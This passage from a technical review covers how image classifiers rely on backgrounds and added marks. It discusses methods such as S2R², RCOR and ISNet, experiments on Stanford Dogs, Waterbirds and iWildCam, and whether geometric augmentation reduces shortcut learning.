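If the most photographed animal has 100 pictures, the target for an animal with 10 is 1 + ln 10, or about 3.3. This would reduce odds of 27:1 to about 2.7:1, so location has more influence on rarely photographed animals.

On two animal datasets, the full method made 22.3% and 8.8% fewer errors than the baseline. Accuracy roughly doubled for animals at new locations. The prior can help in these cases because it depends on distance, and a new location may still be close to an animal's usual one.

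### Segment to Recognize Robustly

Janouskova and colleagues apply the same idea to ordinary classification, in a method they call S2R². It has three steps:

1. **Segmentation.** A detector receives a text prompt such as "full dog" and draws a box around the object. The Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose outlining program, then marks the object's pixels inside the box.
2. **Separate classifiers.** One network trains on the object and another on the background, both with the same labels. A third trains on whole pictures.
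3. **Combination.** A simple rule combines the outputs, for example by averaging the scores, taking the more confident prediction, or learning a weight for each class.

If the detector finds nothing or the outline is unreliable, S2R² falls back on the whole-picture classifier. This fallback only handles failed segmentation, so protection against unusual backgrounds has to come from the combination rule. With a threshold rule, S2R² accepts the object classifier's answer whenever its confidence exceeds a set value, and otherwise takes the more confident of the object and background classifiers' answers. Suppose the threshold is 80%, the object classifier is 90% confident in "beagle" and the background classifier is 99% confident in "basset hound". The threshold rule gives "beagle", whereas always taking the more confident answer would give "basset hound".

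Janouskova and colleagues tested S2R² on Stanford Dogs and on FungiTastic, a set of mushroom photographs with 46,842 training pictures of 215 species. They also used Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds. Each breed has its own type of scene in training, and the scenes are swapped between breeds in the test. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over species for FungiTastic. The object classifier received a rectangular crop, and on Spawrious the background within the crop was also blank.

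| Classifier | Stanford Dogs | FungiTastic | Spawrious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 88.5 | 43.5 | 38.7 |
| Object | 90.0 | 44.0 | 95.4 |
| Background, object's outline visible | 50.8 | 23.8 | 2.4 |
| Background, whole box hidden | 8.1 | 10.6 | 0.2 |
| Object + background, best rule | 89.7 | 46.7 | 88.4 |
| Object + whole picture | 91.5 | 48.7 | 84.2 |
| Two object classifiers | 91.0 | 48.2 | 96.3 |

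The background classifier's 50.8% accuracy on Stanford Dogs came mostly from the dog's outline, since hiding the whole bounding box reduced accuracy to 8.1%. That is still above the 0.8% expected from guessing, but adding the background to the object classifier didn't improve breed recognition.

On FungiTastic, adding a background classifier to an object classifier raised accuracy by 2.7 points. But combining any two networks tends to help, because they make different mistakes. Two object classifiers trained from different random starts scored higher together than the object and background classifiers did. Combining an object classifier with a whole-image classifier beat the two object classifiers by about half a point on FungiTastic and Stanford Dogs, but scored 12 points below them on Spawrious.

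Written records provide better evidence that habitat helps identify mushrooms. When Janouskova and colleagues adjusted the object classifier's output for how often each species occurs in the recorded habitat, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 48.2%. The month and the material the mushroom grew on each added about 1.8 points.

On Spawrious, the threshold rule reached 88.4%, while the other eight rules scored between 35% and 49%. Yet all nine scored at least 99.98% on validation pictures, which had the same scenes as the training set. A developer with only those pictures would have had no basis for choosing the threshold rule.

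They also tested 15 broad ImageNet classes with strongly associated backgrounds. On usual scenes, S2R² scored 98.0%, against 97.3% for the whole-picture classifier. On 226 pictures with unusual scenes, such as a volleyball on snow, it scored 84.3% against 80.9%. Two whole-picture classifiers combined scored 97.9% on usual scenes and 83.9% on unusual ones, so most of S2R²'s gain could also come from combining networks.

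### Combining a crop with the whole picture

The same three researchers dropped the background-only classifier in their next method, RCOR. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, combine a crop of the object with the whole picture instead. A detector proposes boxes and gives each an objectness score w, which measures how likely the box is to contain an object. The classifier labels each crop with confidence p, and RCOR keeps the crop with the highest w × p. It uses that crop's label if

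w × p > w₁ × confidence on the whole picture

where w₁ is the highest objectness score in the picture. Otherwise it uses the whole-picture label. If the chosen crop also has the highest objectness, the weights cancel and the more confident prediction wins. This rule has no weights to learn, which is an advantage with little data, but a confident mistake caused by the background can still win.

| Test | Whole picture | Object crop | Combined |
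|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Dogs | 72.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |
| FungiTastic | 47.6 | 45.0 | 48.2 |
| CounterAnimal, common scenes | 87.3 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| CounterAnimal, rare scenes | 71.6 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 88.5 | 92.1 | 91.4 |
| Spawrious, exchanged scenes | 37.9 | 94.3 | 83.0 |

The Stanford Dogs scores are lower than those for S2R², partly because Janouskova and colleagues used a smaller network and avoided one already trained on ImageNet's labels, as the dog pictures come from ImageNet. The Waterbirds test uses a corrected version of the dataset, so its scores are not comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues.

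Context helped most clearly on FungiTastic, where cropping lost 2.6 points and combining the crop with the whole picture recovered them. For dogs, the crop accounted for nearly all of the improvement. On Waterbirds and Spawrious, where the backgrounds are misleading, adding the whole picture made the crop's result worse, by less than a point on Waterbirds and by 11 points on Spawrious.

On CounterAnimal, RCOR improved accuracy on both common and rare scenes. Cropping each picture to its center alone produced most of the same gain, with accuracy of 89.7% on common scenes and 76.7% on rare ones. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the animal larger in the picture.

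### Can a small dataset show which associations are stable?

The main objection is that a small dataset may have too few pictures to measure the habitat's likelihood ratio, let alone to show that the ratio holds elsewhere. With 30 pictures of each species, a marsh would appear in about 24 pictures of A and 6 of B, which gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for the 4:1 ratio of 1.9:1 to 8.4:1. With 1,000 pictures of each, the interval narrows to 3.5:1 to 4.5:1.

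But a developer can't tell from 1,000 pictures from one region whether the ratio holds in another, and has to compare regions to find out. Dividing the 30 pictures of each species among three regions leaves 10 in each, and the interval widens to between 1.1:1 and 14:1. The ratio could differ greatly between regions without the developer noticing.

Janouskova and colleagues also tried S2R² with 1 to 50 training pictures per class. They labelled each test picture by comparing its features from a large pretrained network with those of the training pictures. Adding the background often lowered accuracy with one of the two networks, and sometimes with the other.

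Supporters of separate models can reply that a single classifier trained in the ordinary way on a small dataset also learns unreliable associations, but they are hidden inside the network. With separate outputs, a developer can see when the label depends on the background. In one FungiTastic example, the whole-picture and background classifiers were both confident and correct, probably because a training picture showed the same hand from a similar viewpoint. Janouskova and colleagues warn against eating a mushroom on such evidence if the object classifier is uncertain.

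A developer can also reduce the background's weight, or set it to zero in a new region, without retraining the object classifier. Adjusting the weight precisely is harder when the second model receives the whole picture, as in RCOR, because its confidence mixes evidence from the object and the scene. Removing that model therefore also removes evidence about the object.

Eastwood and colleagues go further and re-estimate the background's meaning in the new region without any new labels. Suppose the bird classifier is right for 75% of each species, and labels 35% of the birds in marshes as A. If a is the true share of A, then

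0.75a + 0.25(1 − a) = 0.35

so a = 0.2. The marsh now favours B by 4:1, and the developer can update the background model accordingly. In a test on artificial data, the misleading feature matched the label 95% and 70% of the time in two training sets, but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training scored 9.9%. The stable feature alone allowed 75%, and re-estimating the other raised accuracy to 89.2%, close to the maximum of 90%. On a set of medical images, however, the method did no better than well-tuned alternatives.

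Solving for a also magnifies errors in the measured share. An error of one percentage point in the 35% becomes two points in a if the bird classifier is 75% accurate, and ten points if it is 55% accurate. Species that look alike therefore need many more unlabelled pictures, although these are the species for which habitat would help most. The method also requires training pictures from several environments to identify in advance which features are stable, and a small collection from one region doesn't provide them.

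## Does augmentation remove the shortcut? Experiments with marks added to Stanford Dogs

A marsh behind a sparrow can be real evidence of its species, but a shape added by an experimenter can't be, so any reliance on that shape is a shortcut. Biased, standard and deceiving tests measure this reliance directly. Bassi and colleagues used these tests on Stanford Dogs in two studies published in 2024. They wanted to evaluate ISNet, a training method that penalises background influence, and did not set out to test augmentation. But in the first study they also trained networks on two other marked datasets with rotation, shifts and flips, and those results show whether a shortcut can survive augmentation.

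### Three breeds and three shapes

In the first study, Bassi and colleagues took three breeds from Stanford Dogs and added a shape to the background of each picture: a triangle for pugs, a circle for Tibetan mastiffs and a square for Pekingese. They used 300 pictures for training and 201 for testing. They didn't use augmentation, because it could erase the shapes. The standard classifier was a VGG-19, a convolutional network with 19 layers.

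They report F1 scores. For one breed, precision p is the share of pictures labelled "pug" that really show pugs, and recall r is the share of pugs that get the label "pug". The two combine as

F1 = 2pr/(p + r)

and the macro-average is the mean over the breeds. The standard classifier scored 0.926 on the biased test, 0.419 on the standard test and 0.071 on the deceiving test. In numbers of pictures, it was right on 192, 89 and 10 of the 201. Guessing would get about 67 right, so the classifier did much worse than guessing when the shapes were misleading.

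The paper's text gives the standard score as 0.546, while its table gives 0.419. The 89 correct answers are 44% of the test set, which fits the table better.

The same kind of network scored 0.556 when Bassi and colleagues trained it without shapes. Besides adding a false clue, the shapes therefore kept the network from learning as much about the dogs as it could have. The gap of 0.137 is about 2.8 times the standard deviation of the difference, calculated from the published uncertainties, which account for the small number of test pictures but not for variation between training runs.

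Even 0.556 is a poor score for three breeds that look quite different. The likely reason is that the published ISNet procedure starts from random weights, and 300 pictures are too few to train a network of this size that way.

### Two tasks with augmentation

The other two tasks used rotation, shifts and flips. One was to classify chest X-rays as COVID-19, pneumonia or normal, with 13,932 images for training and validation. The other was to detect rosy cheeks, high cheekbones and smiling in 30,000 photographs of faces. Both used a DenseNet121, a 121-layer network, and both had background shapes that indicated the label. The table gives F1 scores for the standard classifiers.

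| Task | Augmentation | Biased | Standard | Deceiving | Standard test, trained without shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | None | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 | 0.556 |
| X-rays | Rotation, shifts, flips | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 | 0.546 |
| Faces | Rotation, shifts, flips | 0.974 | 0.641 | 0.398 | 0.802 |

Augmentation did not remove the shortcut in these two tasks. Both networks' F1 scores fell by about a third of a point when the shapes were removed, and by more when the shapes were misleading. Training with shapes also impaired what the networks learned about lungs and faces. On the standard test, the X-ray network scored 21% lower than its counterpart trained without shapes, and the face network scored 20% lower. The difference was 25% for the dog network, which was trained without augmentation.

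This result is plausible because some augmented copies still contain the mark, as calculated earlier for a corner mark. The test pictures were not augmented, so the shape was always present in the biased and deceiving tests.

From the biased to the deceiving test, the score fell by 0.855 for dogs and by about 0.58 for X-rays and faces. The falls for X-rays and faces were about a third smaller, but this may not be due to augmentation. The dog experiment also had a different network, far fewer pictures and a different kind of object, and any of these could explain the difference. The scores are also not fully comparable, because a face can have several of the attributes at once, while a dog has only one breed.

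The X-ray test images came from hospitals that had supplied no training images, so some of the loss on the standard test is due to the change of hospital. The biased score of 0.775 is also surprisingly low for a test in which the shape indicates the correct class. Another network, AG-Sononet, scored 0.943 on the same images, so the shapes were easy enough to find, and the DenseNet121 must have relied on them less. Augmentation may be the reason, but AG-Sononet has a different architecture, and Bassi and colleagues did not train the DenseNet121 without augmentation for comparison.

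### All 120 breeds, and handwritten digits

In the second study, which introduced a faster version of ISNet, Bassi and colleagues used all 120 breeds and the white numbers in the top left corner. They set aside 20% of the training pictures for validation, which left about 80 per breed for training. They trained the standard classifier, a ResNet-50, from random weights for 200 epochs, again without augmentation.

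They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), averaged over all pairs of breeds. For a pair such as beagles and basset hounds, it is the probability that a beagle picture gets a higher "beagle" score than a basset hound picture. The classifier reached an AUC of 1 on the biased test, 0.547 on the standard test and 0.454 on the deceiving test. Trained without numbers, it reached 0.809. Guessing gives 0.5, so the network learned almost nothing about dogs from the marked pictures.

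The deceiving score looks mild next to the 0.071 for three breeds mostly because of how the AUC is calculated. Suppose a classifier uses only the number, and a beagle carries the number for pugs. The classifier will wrongly label the beagle a pug. But in the comparison between beagles and basset hounds, usually neither picture carries the beagle number, so the result is random. With 120 breeds, nearly all comparisons are like this, so a classifier that got every label wrong could still have an AUC just under 0.5.

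Bassi and colleagues ran a similar test on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. In each picture they turned one pixel in the top row white, choosing the first pixel for a 0, the second for a 1 and so on. In the deceiving test, the white pixel was one place further to the right, except for a 9, where it was the first pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures without augmentation was 100% accurate on the biased test, 65.4% on the standard test and 12.4% on the deceiving test. Trained without the white pixels, it reached 98.5%.

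Without the mark, the digit network kept much of its ability to classify pictures, while the dog network kept almost none. This agrees with the view that networks rely more on the background when the object is hard to classify, but the difference could also arise because the digit experiment had about four times as many training pictures, a smaller network and a less conspicuous mark. The digit experiment does show that a strong shortcut can arise with 40,000 training pictures of classes that are easy to tell apart, so neither a small dataset nor similar classes are necessary for one.

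### How ISNet penalises the background

ISNet leaves the mark in the picture and trains the network not to use it. For each training picture, it works as follows:

1. **Outline the dog.** Bassi and colleagues used DeepMAC, a pretrained outlining program, to turn the bounding boxes in Stanford Dogs into masks.
2. **Make the heatmaps.** The network classifies the picture, and layer-wise relevance propagation produces a heatmap for every class, not only for the highest-scoring one.
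3. **Compare background with dog.** ISNet ignores the sign of each value in a heatmap, divides it by the average inside the dog, and sets the dog's own pixels to zero.
4. **Reduce the heatmap to one number.** It ranks the remaining values from highest to lowest and takes a weighted average r, with weights 1, d, d² and so on.
5. **Calculate the loss.** With the usual settings, the background loss simplifies to ln(1 + r). ISNet adds it to the classification loss and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total.

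The division in step 3 closes the loophole of ignoring the whole picture, because r stays the same if the influence of all pixels halves. A second term, the foreground loss, keeps the total influence of the dog's pixels within a normal range, so that the heatmaps neither vanish nor explode. The full loss is

total = (1 − P) × classification loss + P × (w₁ × background loss + w₂ × foreground loss)

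where P sets the strength of the penalty. Bassi and colleagues used values of P between 0.8 and 0.9 for the 120 breeds.

The number d determines how strongly ISNet penalises a small mark. For example, a picture of 100 pixels might have one background pixel with five times the average influence of a dog pixel, while the rest of the background has none. With d = 1, r is a plain average of 0.05 and the loss is 0.05. With d = 0.9, r is 0.5 and the loss is 0.41. With d = 0, only the most influential background pixel counts, so r is 5 and the loss is 1.79. Lower values of d therefore protect better against marks, but they can make training unstable. Most of the networks for 120 breeds used d = 0.999. In a picture 224 pixels wide, this gives 63% of the weight to the 1,000 most influential pixels, about 2% of the picture.

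ISNet also reduces noise in its heatmaps by adding a constant to the denominator in relevance propagation. Without the constant, the method divides by each unit's value, which produces very large shares when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 5.00 and −4.99, the unit's value is 0.01, and the inputs receive 500 and −499 times its relevance. Adding 0.01 to the denominator halves both shares. Bassi and colleagues argue that this noise reduction is why ISNet can train deep networks where penalties based on plain gradients fail.

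Once training is over, the network needs neither masks nor heatmaps and runs as fast as an ordinary classifier. The cost lies in training. Bassi and colleagues estimated that training on all 120 breeds would take about two months, so they designed three variants that take about a day:

- **Dual ISNet** makes two heatmaps that each start from all the class scores at once. In a single joint map, positive influence on one class could cancel negative influence on another and hide the mark. The second map therefore contains only positive influence.
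- **Selective ISNet** makes one heatmap, for the class with the lowest score. It explains ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that class. Since p depends on the scores of all the classes, a mark that changes any of them can show up in the map.
- **Stochastic ISNet** picks one class at random for each picture. The highest-scoring class has a 50% chance, and the other 119 share the rest.

### ISNet and its competitors

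The table compares ISNet with other methods on the marked dogs. Dual ISNet stands in for ISNet in the columns for 120 breeds.

| Method | 3 breeds (F1): biased | Standard | Deceiving | 120 breeds (AUC): biased | Standard | Deceiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 | 1 | 0.547 | 0.454 |
| Standard classifier, trained without marks | – | 0.556 | – | – | 0.809 | – |
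| ISNet | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Segmentation pipeline | 0.519 | 0.519 | 0.518 | 0.896 | 0.897 | 0.897 |
| Multi-task U-Net | 0.522 | 0.455 | 0.380 | 0.972 | 0.824 | 0.631 |
| RRR | 0.851 | 0.548 | 0.299 | 0.941 | 0.569 | 0.465 |
| GAIN | 0.935 | 0.445 | 0.100 | 0.804 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| AG-Sononet | 0.956 | 0.214 | 0.019 | 1 | 0.507 | 0.419 |
| Vision transformer | 0.637 | 0.419 | 0.399 | 1 | 0.578 | 0.460 |

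Only ISNet and the segmentation pipeline ignored the marks in both experiments. The pipeline uses early masking, and its scores on the dogs are close to ISNet's. But it has to run a segmentation network as well as a classifier on every new picture, so its X-ray version is about five times larger than ISNet's. When Bassi and colleagues removed the segmentation network after training, the pipeline's F1 on X-rays without added shapes fell from 0.645 to 0.217.

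The multi-task U-Net also learns to outline the dog, but in a separate branch of the same network. On the 120 breeds, its outlines overlapped well with the true ones, but the numbers still affected its labels, so learning to outline the dog doesn't ensure that a network uses only the dog to classify the picture. AG-Sononet and the vision transformer have attention mechanisms, which give more weight to some parts of a picture than to others. Their training doesn't distinguish the dog from the number, so they can give the most weight to the number.

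RRR penalises the input gradients of background pixels, much like the method of Nagano and colleagues. On the 120 breeds, the network reduced this penalty by making the gradients smaller overall instead of focusing on the dogs. ISNet's division prevents such shrinking from lowering the penalty. GAIN, which penalises Grad-CAM heatmaps, failed on three breeds, but on 120 its network ignored the added numbers. Bassi and colleagues explain that a network's late layers can carry background information in the dog's positions, where a Grad-CAM map can't distinguish it from information about the dog. This may or may not happen in a given training run, so a developer can't depend on GAIN.

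Among ISNet's variants, Selective ISNet had an AUC of about 0.80 on the 120 breeds and Stochastic ISNet about 0.86. Also penalising heatmaps at several layers inside the network raised these to 0.900 and 0.885, respectively.

The comparison also gave ISNet help that a developer may not have. Bassi and colleagues chose the strength of its penalty using validation pictures without numbers. They did the same for RRR, GAIN and the multi-task U-Net, so the comparison between these methods was fair. But a developer who doesn't know about a shortcut cannot prepare pictures without it. Bassi and colleagues suggest adding an artificial mark and choosing the settings that resist it, which assumes that the same settings will also work against the unknown shortcut.

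### Natural backgrounds in the same experiments

Bassi and colleagues report finding no relevant natural background bias in Stanford Dogs, and the three-breed results fit this. ISNet, which had to ignore lawns and sofas as well as the added shapes, scored 0.553, and the standard classifier trained without shapes scored 0.556. If the scenes had helped much to identify the breed, ignoring them should have lowered the score. But with only 201 test pictures, a modest effect in either direction could go unnoticed.

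The results for 120 breeds are harder to explain if backgrounds are harmless. Dual ISNet trained on numbered pictures had an AUC of 0.905, compared with 0.809 for the standard classifier trained on pictures without numbers. The segmentation pipeline had nearly the same advantage. Something about limiting the network to the dog helped, even though the test pictures had the same kinds of scenes as the training pictures.

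One possible reason, consistent with the paper's finding, is that the standard classifier memorised individual pictures by details such as a cushion or a lamp. Another is that the masks show where the dog is, which is useful when there are only 80 pictures per breed. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

For the X-rays, augmentation evidently left much of the reliance on natural backgrounds in place. The classifier trained without added shapes, but with rotation, shifts and flips, scored only 0.546 on images from other hospitals. ISNet scored 0.775 with the same augmentation, even though its training images contained the misleading shapes. Bassi and colleagues attribute the difference to features of the original hospitals' images, such as letters and marks outside the lungs.

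### An experiment that would isolate augmentation

The published dog scores all come from training without augmentation, so they don't measure how much rotation, shifts and flips would have helped. To measure this, an experimenter would keep the pictures, marks, network and number of training steps the same and change only the augmentation. This requires training four networks, one for each combination of with or without marks and with or without augmentation. The experimenter would then run the standard test on all four, using unaltered pictures without marks.

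The networks trained without marks are needed for comparison because augmentation usually improves accuracy even when there are no marks. The first row of the table gives rounded F1 scores for three breeds, and the numbers in the second row are invented.

| Augmentation | Trained without marks | Trained with marks | Harm from marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Yes | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.08 |

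Augmentation raises the score of the network trained with marks by 0.16 here. Of that, 0.10 is a general improvement unrelated to the marks, and only the remaining 0.06 is a reduction in the harm they do. The biased and deceiving tests would show how much the augmented network still follows a mark when one is present.

Changing when the mark is added would help to explain the result. Normally it is added before augmentation, so it moves with the dog and sometimes leaves the frame. An experimenter could instead rotate and shift the photograph first, then add the mark, always in the same place. Any reduction in harm would then come from learning the dogs better, as in the theory of Shen and colleagues, because the mark would be as strong as before. In a third version, the experimenter would also add the mark after augmentation, but leave it out of as many copies as would normally lose it. Comparing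 this with the second version would show the effect of erasing the mark, and comparing it with the normal order would show the effect of moving and tilting it.

The experiments should also vary the type of mark. The white pixels on the digits differ only in position, so augmentation should weaken them much more than it weakens a number. A flip would be useful to test on its own because it never removes a number in the corner.

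The experiment would need more test pictures than the 201 in the three-breed study. At 50% accuracy, the standard deviation from chance alone is 3.5 percentage points with 201 pictures, but about 0.5 points with the full dataset's 8,580 test pictures. The experiment would also need several training runs per condition, each starting from different random weights.

In the 120-breed study, Bassi and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on validation pictures with added numbers. This choice may favour an early version that relies heavily on the numbers, because a network can use them to do almost perfectly on those pictures before it has learned anything about dogs. Training every network for a fixed number of steps would avoid this problem. The experimenter could then repeat the comparison with pretrained networks, which the 120-breed study deliberately left out.

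## Does geometric augmentation help against natural backgrounds?

Rotating or shifting a picture can push a number in its corner out of the frame, but a lawn or a lake mostly stays in view. Nauen and colleagues note that standard augmentations largely preserve a picture's composition. If rotations, shifts and flips reduce reliance on natural backgrounds, they probably do so indirectly, by changing what the network learns about the object.

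Higher accuracy on ordinary test photographs doesn't settle the matter, because a network can improve on them while relying more on the background.

### Accuracy gains without a background test

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Recent Deep Learning Architectures for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification*, Valev, Schumann and colleagues (2018) trained networks on Stanford Cars, which has 16,185 photographs of 196 car models, with about 40 per model for training. The table gives the accuracy of VGG16, an older convolutional network.

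| Augmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.7% |
| Flips | 86.6% |
| Flips and rotation | 86.6% |
| Flips and image noise | 86.7% |
| Flips and motion blur | 86.8% |

With flips, the network labelled about 230 more of the 8,041 test pictures correctly. Valev and colleagues explain that a car can be photographed from either side, so flipping removes any accidental preference for one side in the training pictures. They think rotation added nothing because the cars were already well aligned. The last four rows differ by at most 16 pictures, which is too few to rank noise or blur above flips alone.

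These results don't measure background reliance. Valev and colleagues cropped every picture to the car's bounding box, which removed most of the background before training. The test pictures also came from the same collection as the training pictures, so testing on them couldn't reveal reliance on a shortcut such as a showroom that often appears with one car model.

Fatima and colleagues did change the background. They compared two ResNet-50 networks. One, by their account, had no augmentation, and the other was trained with a heavy mix of AutoAugment (a selection of geometric and colour changes), random erasing, CutMix, and MixUp, which blends two pictures and their labels. The mix raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.1% to 80.3%. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost when objects appeared on a random background instead of their own.

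| Object's share of the picture | Centre, no augmentation | Centre, heavy augmentation | Corner, no augmentation | Corner, heavy augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 29.9 | 36.0 | 25.5 | 34.0 |
| 9/64 | 28.0 | 32.4 | 25.1 | 38.5 |
| 1/4 | 19.3 | 27.8 | 17.6 | 31.8 |

The loss of accuracy was larger with augmentation in all six cases. For the two smaller object sizes at the centre, this is mainly because the augmented network started from a higher accuracy, and the loss as a share of that accuracy hardly changed. For objects in the corner, augmentation lowered accuracy on random backgrounds, from 46.6% to 36.4% for the largest objects. The augmentation mix included MixUp and CutMix, which are not geometric, and the experiment can't show which part of the mix was responsible.

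Varying the backgrounds worked much better. When Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of pictures from every combination of background, size and position, the loss for the smallest centred objects was only 7.7 points.

### Crops and flips on Waterbirds

Classifiers trained on Waterbirds with crops and flips still rely on the background. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks with random flips and with crops that kept 70% to 100% of the image's area. The networks did poorly when the bird and the background conflicted. They also did poorly on the reversed task, where they had to name the background and the bird was the misleading feature.

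Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same crops and flips and report a worst-group accuracy of 68.9% for a ResNet-50. They also compared five ways of preparing the training pictures: no augmentation, crops and flips, MixUp with crops and flips, random erasing, and AugMix, which blends several altered versions of one picture. But before testing each network, they changed it in three steps:

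1. They discarded the final layer, which turns the network's features into class scores.
2. They took a separate set of pictures with equal numbers from each group, so that the scene no longer predicted the kind of bird.
3. They trained a new final layer on those pictures and left the rest of the network unchanged.

For the network trained with crops and flips, this procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 68.9% to 91.1%. The network had therefore learned a lot about the birds, but its original final layer gave too much weight to the background.

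After this retraining, AugMix did best, but the network trained without augmentation was competitive. Izmailov and colleagues show each method's scores only in a bar chart. The code in their appendix reverses the definitions of "no augmentation" and "default augmentation". This is probably a labelling slip, but if the experiments used those names, the two results would be swapped.

The comparison measures how useful the features are once the link between bird and background has been removed, not how much each original classifier relied on the background. These two measures can rank classifiers differently. On photographs of faces, for example, training without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before the final layer was replaced and the highest afterwards. Augmentation could likewise change a classifier's reliance on the background without changing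 the quality of its features.

Waterbirds also leaves little room for augmentation to improve the features. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with only a new final layer trained on Waterbirds, reached 88.2% accuracy in the worst group. Fine-tuning the whole network on Waterbirds before training the new final layer raised this to 92.9%.

### Generic and targeted augmentation

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, give a theoretical reason to expect little from flips. Using camera traps as their main example, they divide the contents of a picture into four parts:

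- the animal
- noise that varies from picture to picture, such as the direction the animal faces
- robust background features, such as savanna or forest, which also help to predict the species at new cameras
- spurious background features, such as the number of trees, which differ between cameras but don't help to predict the species elsewhere.

Generic augmentation changes only the noise. Targeted augmentation randomises the spurious background features and keeps the robust ones, while domain-invariant augmentation randomises both.

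Suppose one training camera overlooks a savanna with two trees and another overlooks a forest with three. If elephants appear only at the first, "savanna" and "two trees" predict them equally well. Any number of additional pictures from the same two cameras would fail to separate these features, and so would flipped copies, because flipping doesn't change the number of trees. Pasting the elephants onto savanna backgrounds with different numbers of trees would separate them.

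The mathematical version predicts a number y instead of a species:

y = β_obj · x_obj + β_robust · μ_robust + random error

Here x_obj describes the animal, μ_robust describes the camera's habitat, and each β is a list of weights. The model has to infer the habitat from background features that vary around the camera's typical values. These typical values have variance τ² between cameras, and the features have variance σ² between pictures from one camera. The ratio γ² = τ²/σ² is large when pictures from the same camera look alike.

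Let D be the number of training cameras and p the total number of background features, robust and spurious. If D is smaller than p, Gao and colleagues prove that the expected excess error at new cameras, compared with the best possible linear model, satisfies

excess error ≥ C × (1 − D/p), where C = τ²γ²‖β_robust‖²/(1 + γ²)

Domain-invariant augmentation produces a model that does not use the background at all, and the excess error of that model is also C. Gao and colleagues' simulations use 5 robust and 500 spurious features, so p = 505. With 100 cameras, the excess error is at least 0.80C, so the model gets at most a fifth of the benefit that the habitat could provide. With 400 cameras, the lower limit falls to 0.21C.

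Generic augmentation does not change this limit, even with unlimited pictures from each camera. With targeted augmentation, the model no longer uses the 500 spurious features. Once there are enough cameras to learn the 5 robust features, its excess error falls roughly in proportion to (log D)/D.

The result for generic augmentation follows largely from its definition, since Gao and colleagues assume that it doesn't change the background. This is nearly true of flips. Rotations and shifts fit the definition less well because they can push a background object such as a tree out of the frame, though they seldom remove an entire setting such as a savanna.

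The theorem also assumes unlimited data. In the simulations, generic augmentation did not reduce the error at new cameras with 100,000 training examples, but it did with 5,000, because it kept the model from memorising individual examples by their noise. The error was still much higher than with targeted augmentation when there were fewer than 1,000 cameras.

### Results from wildlife cameras

Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on iWildCam pictures from 243 cameras. Their targeted augmentation, Copy-Paste, cuts out the animal and pastes it onto a background from a camera that has also photographed that species. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over species and multiplied by 100.

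| Training | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 46.5 | 30.2 |
| RandAugment | 48.9 | 33.3 |
| MixUp | 45.5 | 28.9 |
| CutMix | 45.2 | 28.4 |
| Copy-Paste, any background | 47.1 | 34.7 |
| Copy-Paste, same species' backgrounds | 50.2 | 36.5 |

RandAugment improved the score at new cameras by 3.1 points, about half the gain from the better version of Copy-Paste, but it also improved the score at familiar cameras by 2.4 points. Networks that do better at familiar cameras generally do better at new ones too, and Gao and colleagues found that generic augmentations followed this pattern. The network trained with Copy-Paste did better at new cameras than its score at familiar ones would predict. RandAugment therefore seems to have improved the classifier overall without making it unusually resistant to new surroundings.

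RandAugment combines geometric and colour changes, so these scores don't isolate the effect of geometric changes. Gao and colleagues added random flips to every augmentation method, but MixUp and CutMix still scored below the network without augmentation, so the flips didn't offset whatever harm those two methods did. The drop from familiar to new cameras doesn't measure only background reliance, because new cameras can also differ in lighting and in which animals pass them.

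At new cameras, the version of Copy-Paste that kept the habitat scored 1.8 points higher than the version that pasted animals onto any background. This supports the view that some of the background is useful evidence. But even the second version beat RandAugment there, by 1.4 points.

### Moving, turning and resizing only the object

*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested five object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and label them, on everyday photographs. It changed one object in each photograph and left the surroundings in place, filling the hole with generated background. The table gives the averages for the altered objects, where a relative score of 1 means detection was as good as on the original photographs.

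| Change to the object | Relative detection score | Change in number of detections |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 0.57 | −30.2% |
| Shrunk | 0.81 | −18.9% |
| Moved | 0.94 | −9.3% |
| Enlarged | 1.05 | +4.6% |

Moving an object had little effect, so there may be little dependence on position for training on shifted pictures to correct. Rotation had the largest effect, but it changes both the object's appearance and its relation to the scene. A detector may fail to recognise a tilted chair whatever the background. Rotating the whole picture by the same angle would help to separate the two effects, because it tilts the chair but keeps its relation to the floor.

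Measurements by Fatima and colleagues suggest that size matters more than position for classifiers too. For their ResNet-50 without augmentation, moving the smallest objects from the centre to the corner of their own background lowered accuracy by 6.1 points, while shrinking centred objects from a quarter of the picture to a sixteenth lowered it by 27.3 points. If these results carry over to small fine-grained datasets, changes in scale may matter more than shifts.

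### How augmentation could still help

More views of rare poses could make the object better evidence of its class. In the model of Shen and colleagues, flipped copies let the network learn a rare pose sooner, but they could also help a network that has already learned to use the lawn. Suppose the dog's appearance points to the correct one of two breeds in 70% of pictures and the lawn does so in 75%. Alavi's model adds up the evidence, with weights of 0.85 for the dog and 1.10 for the lawn, so its prediction follows the lawn whenever the two disagree.

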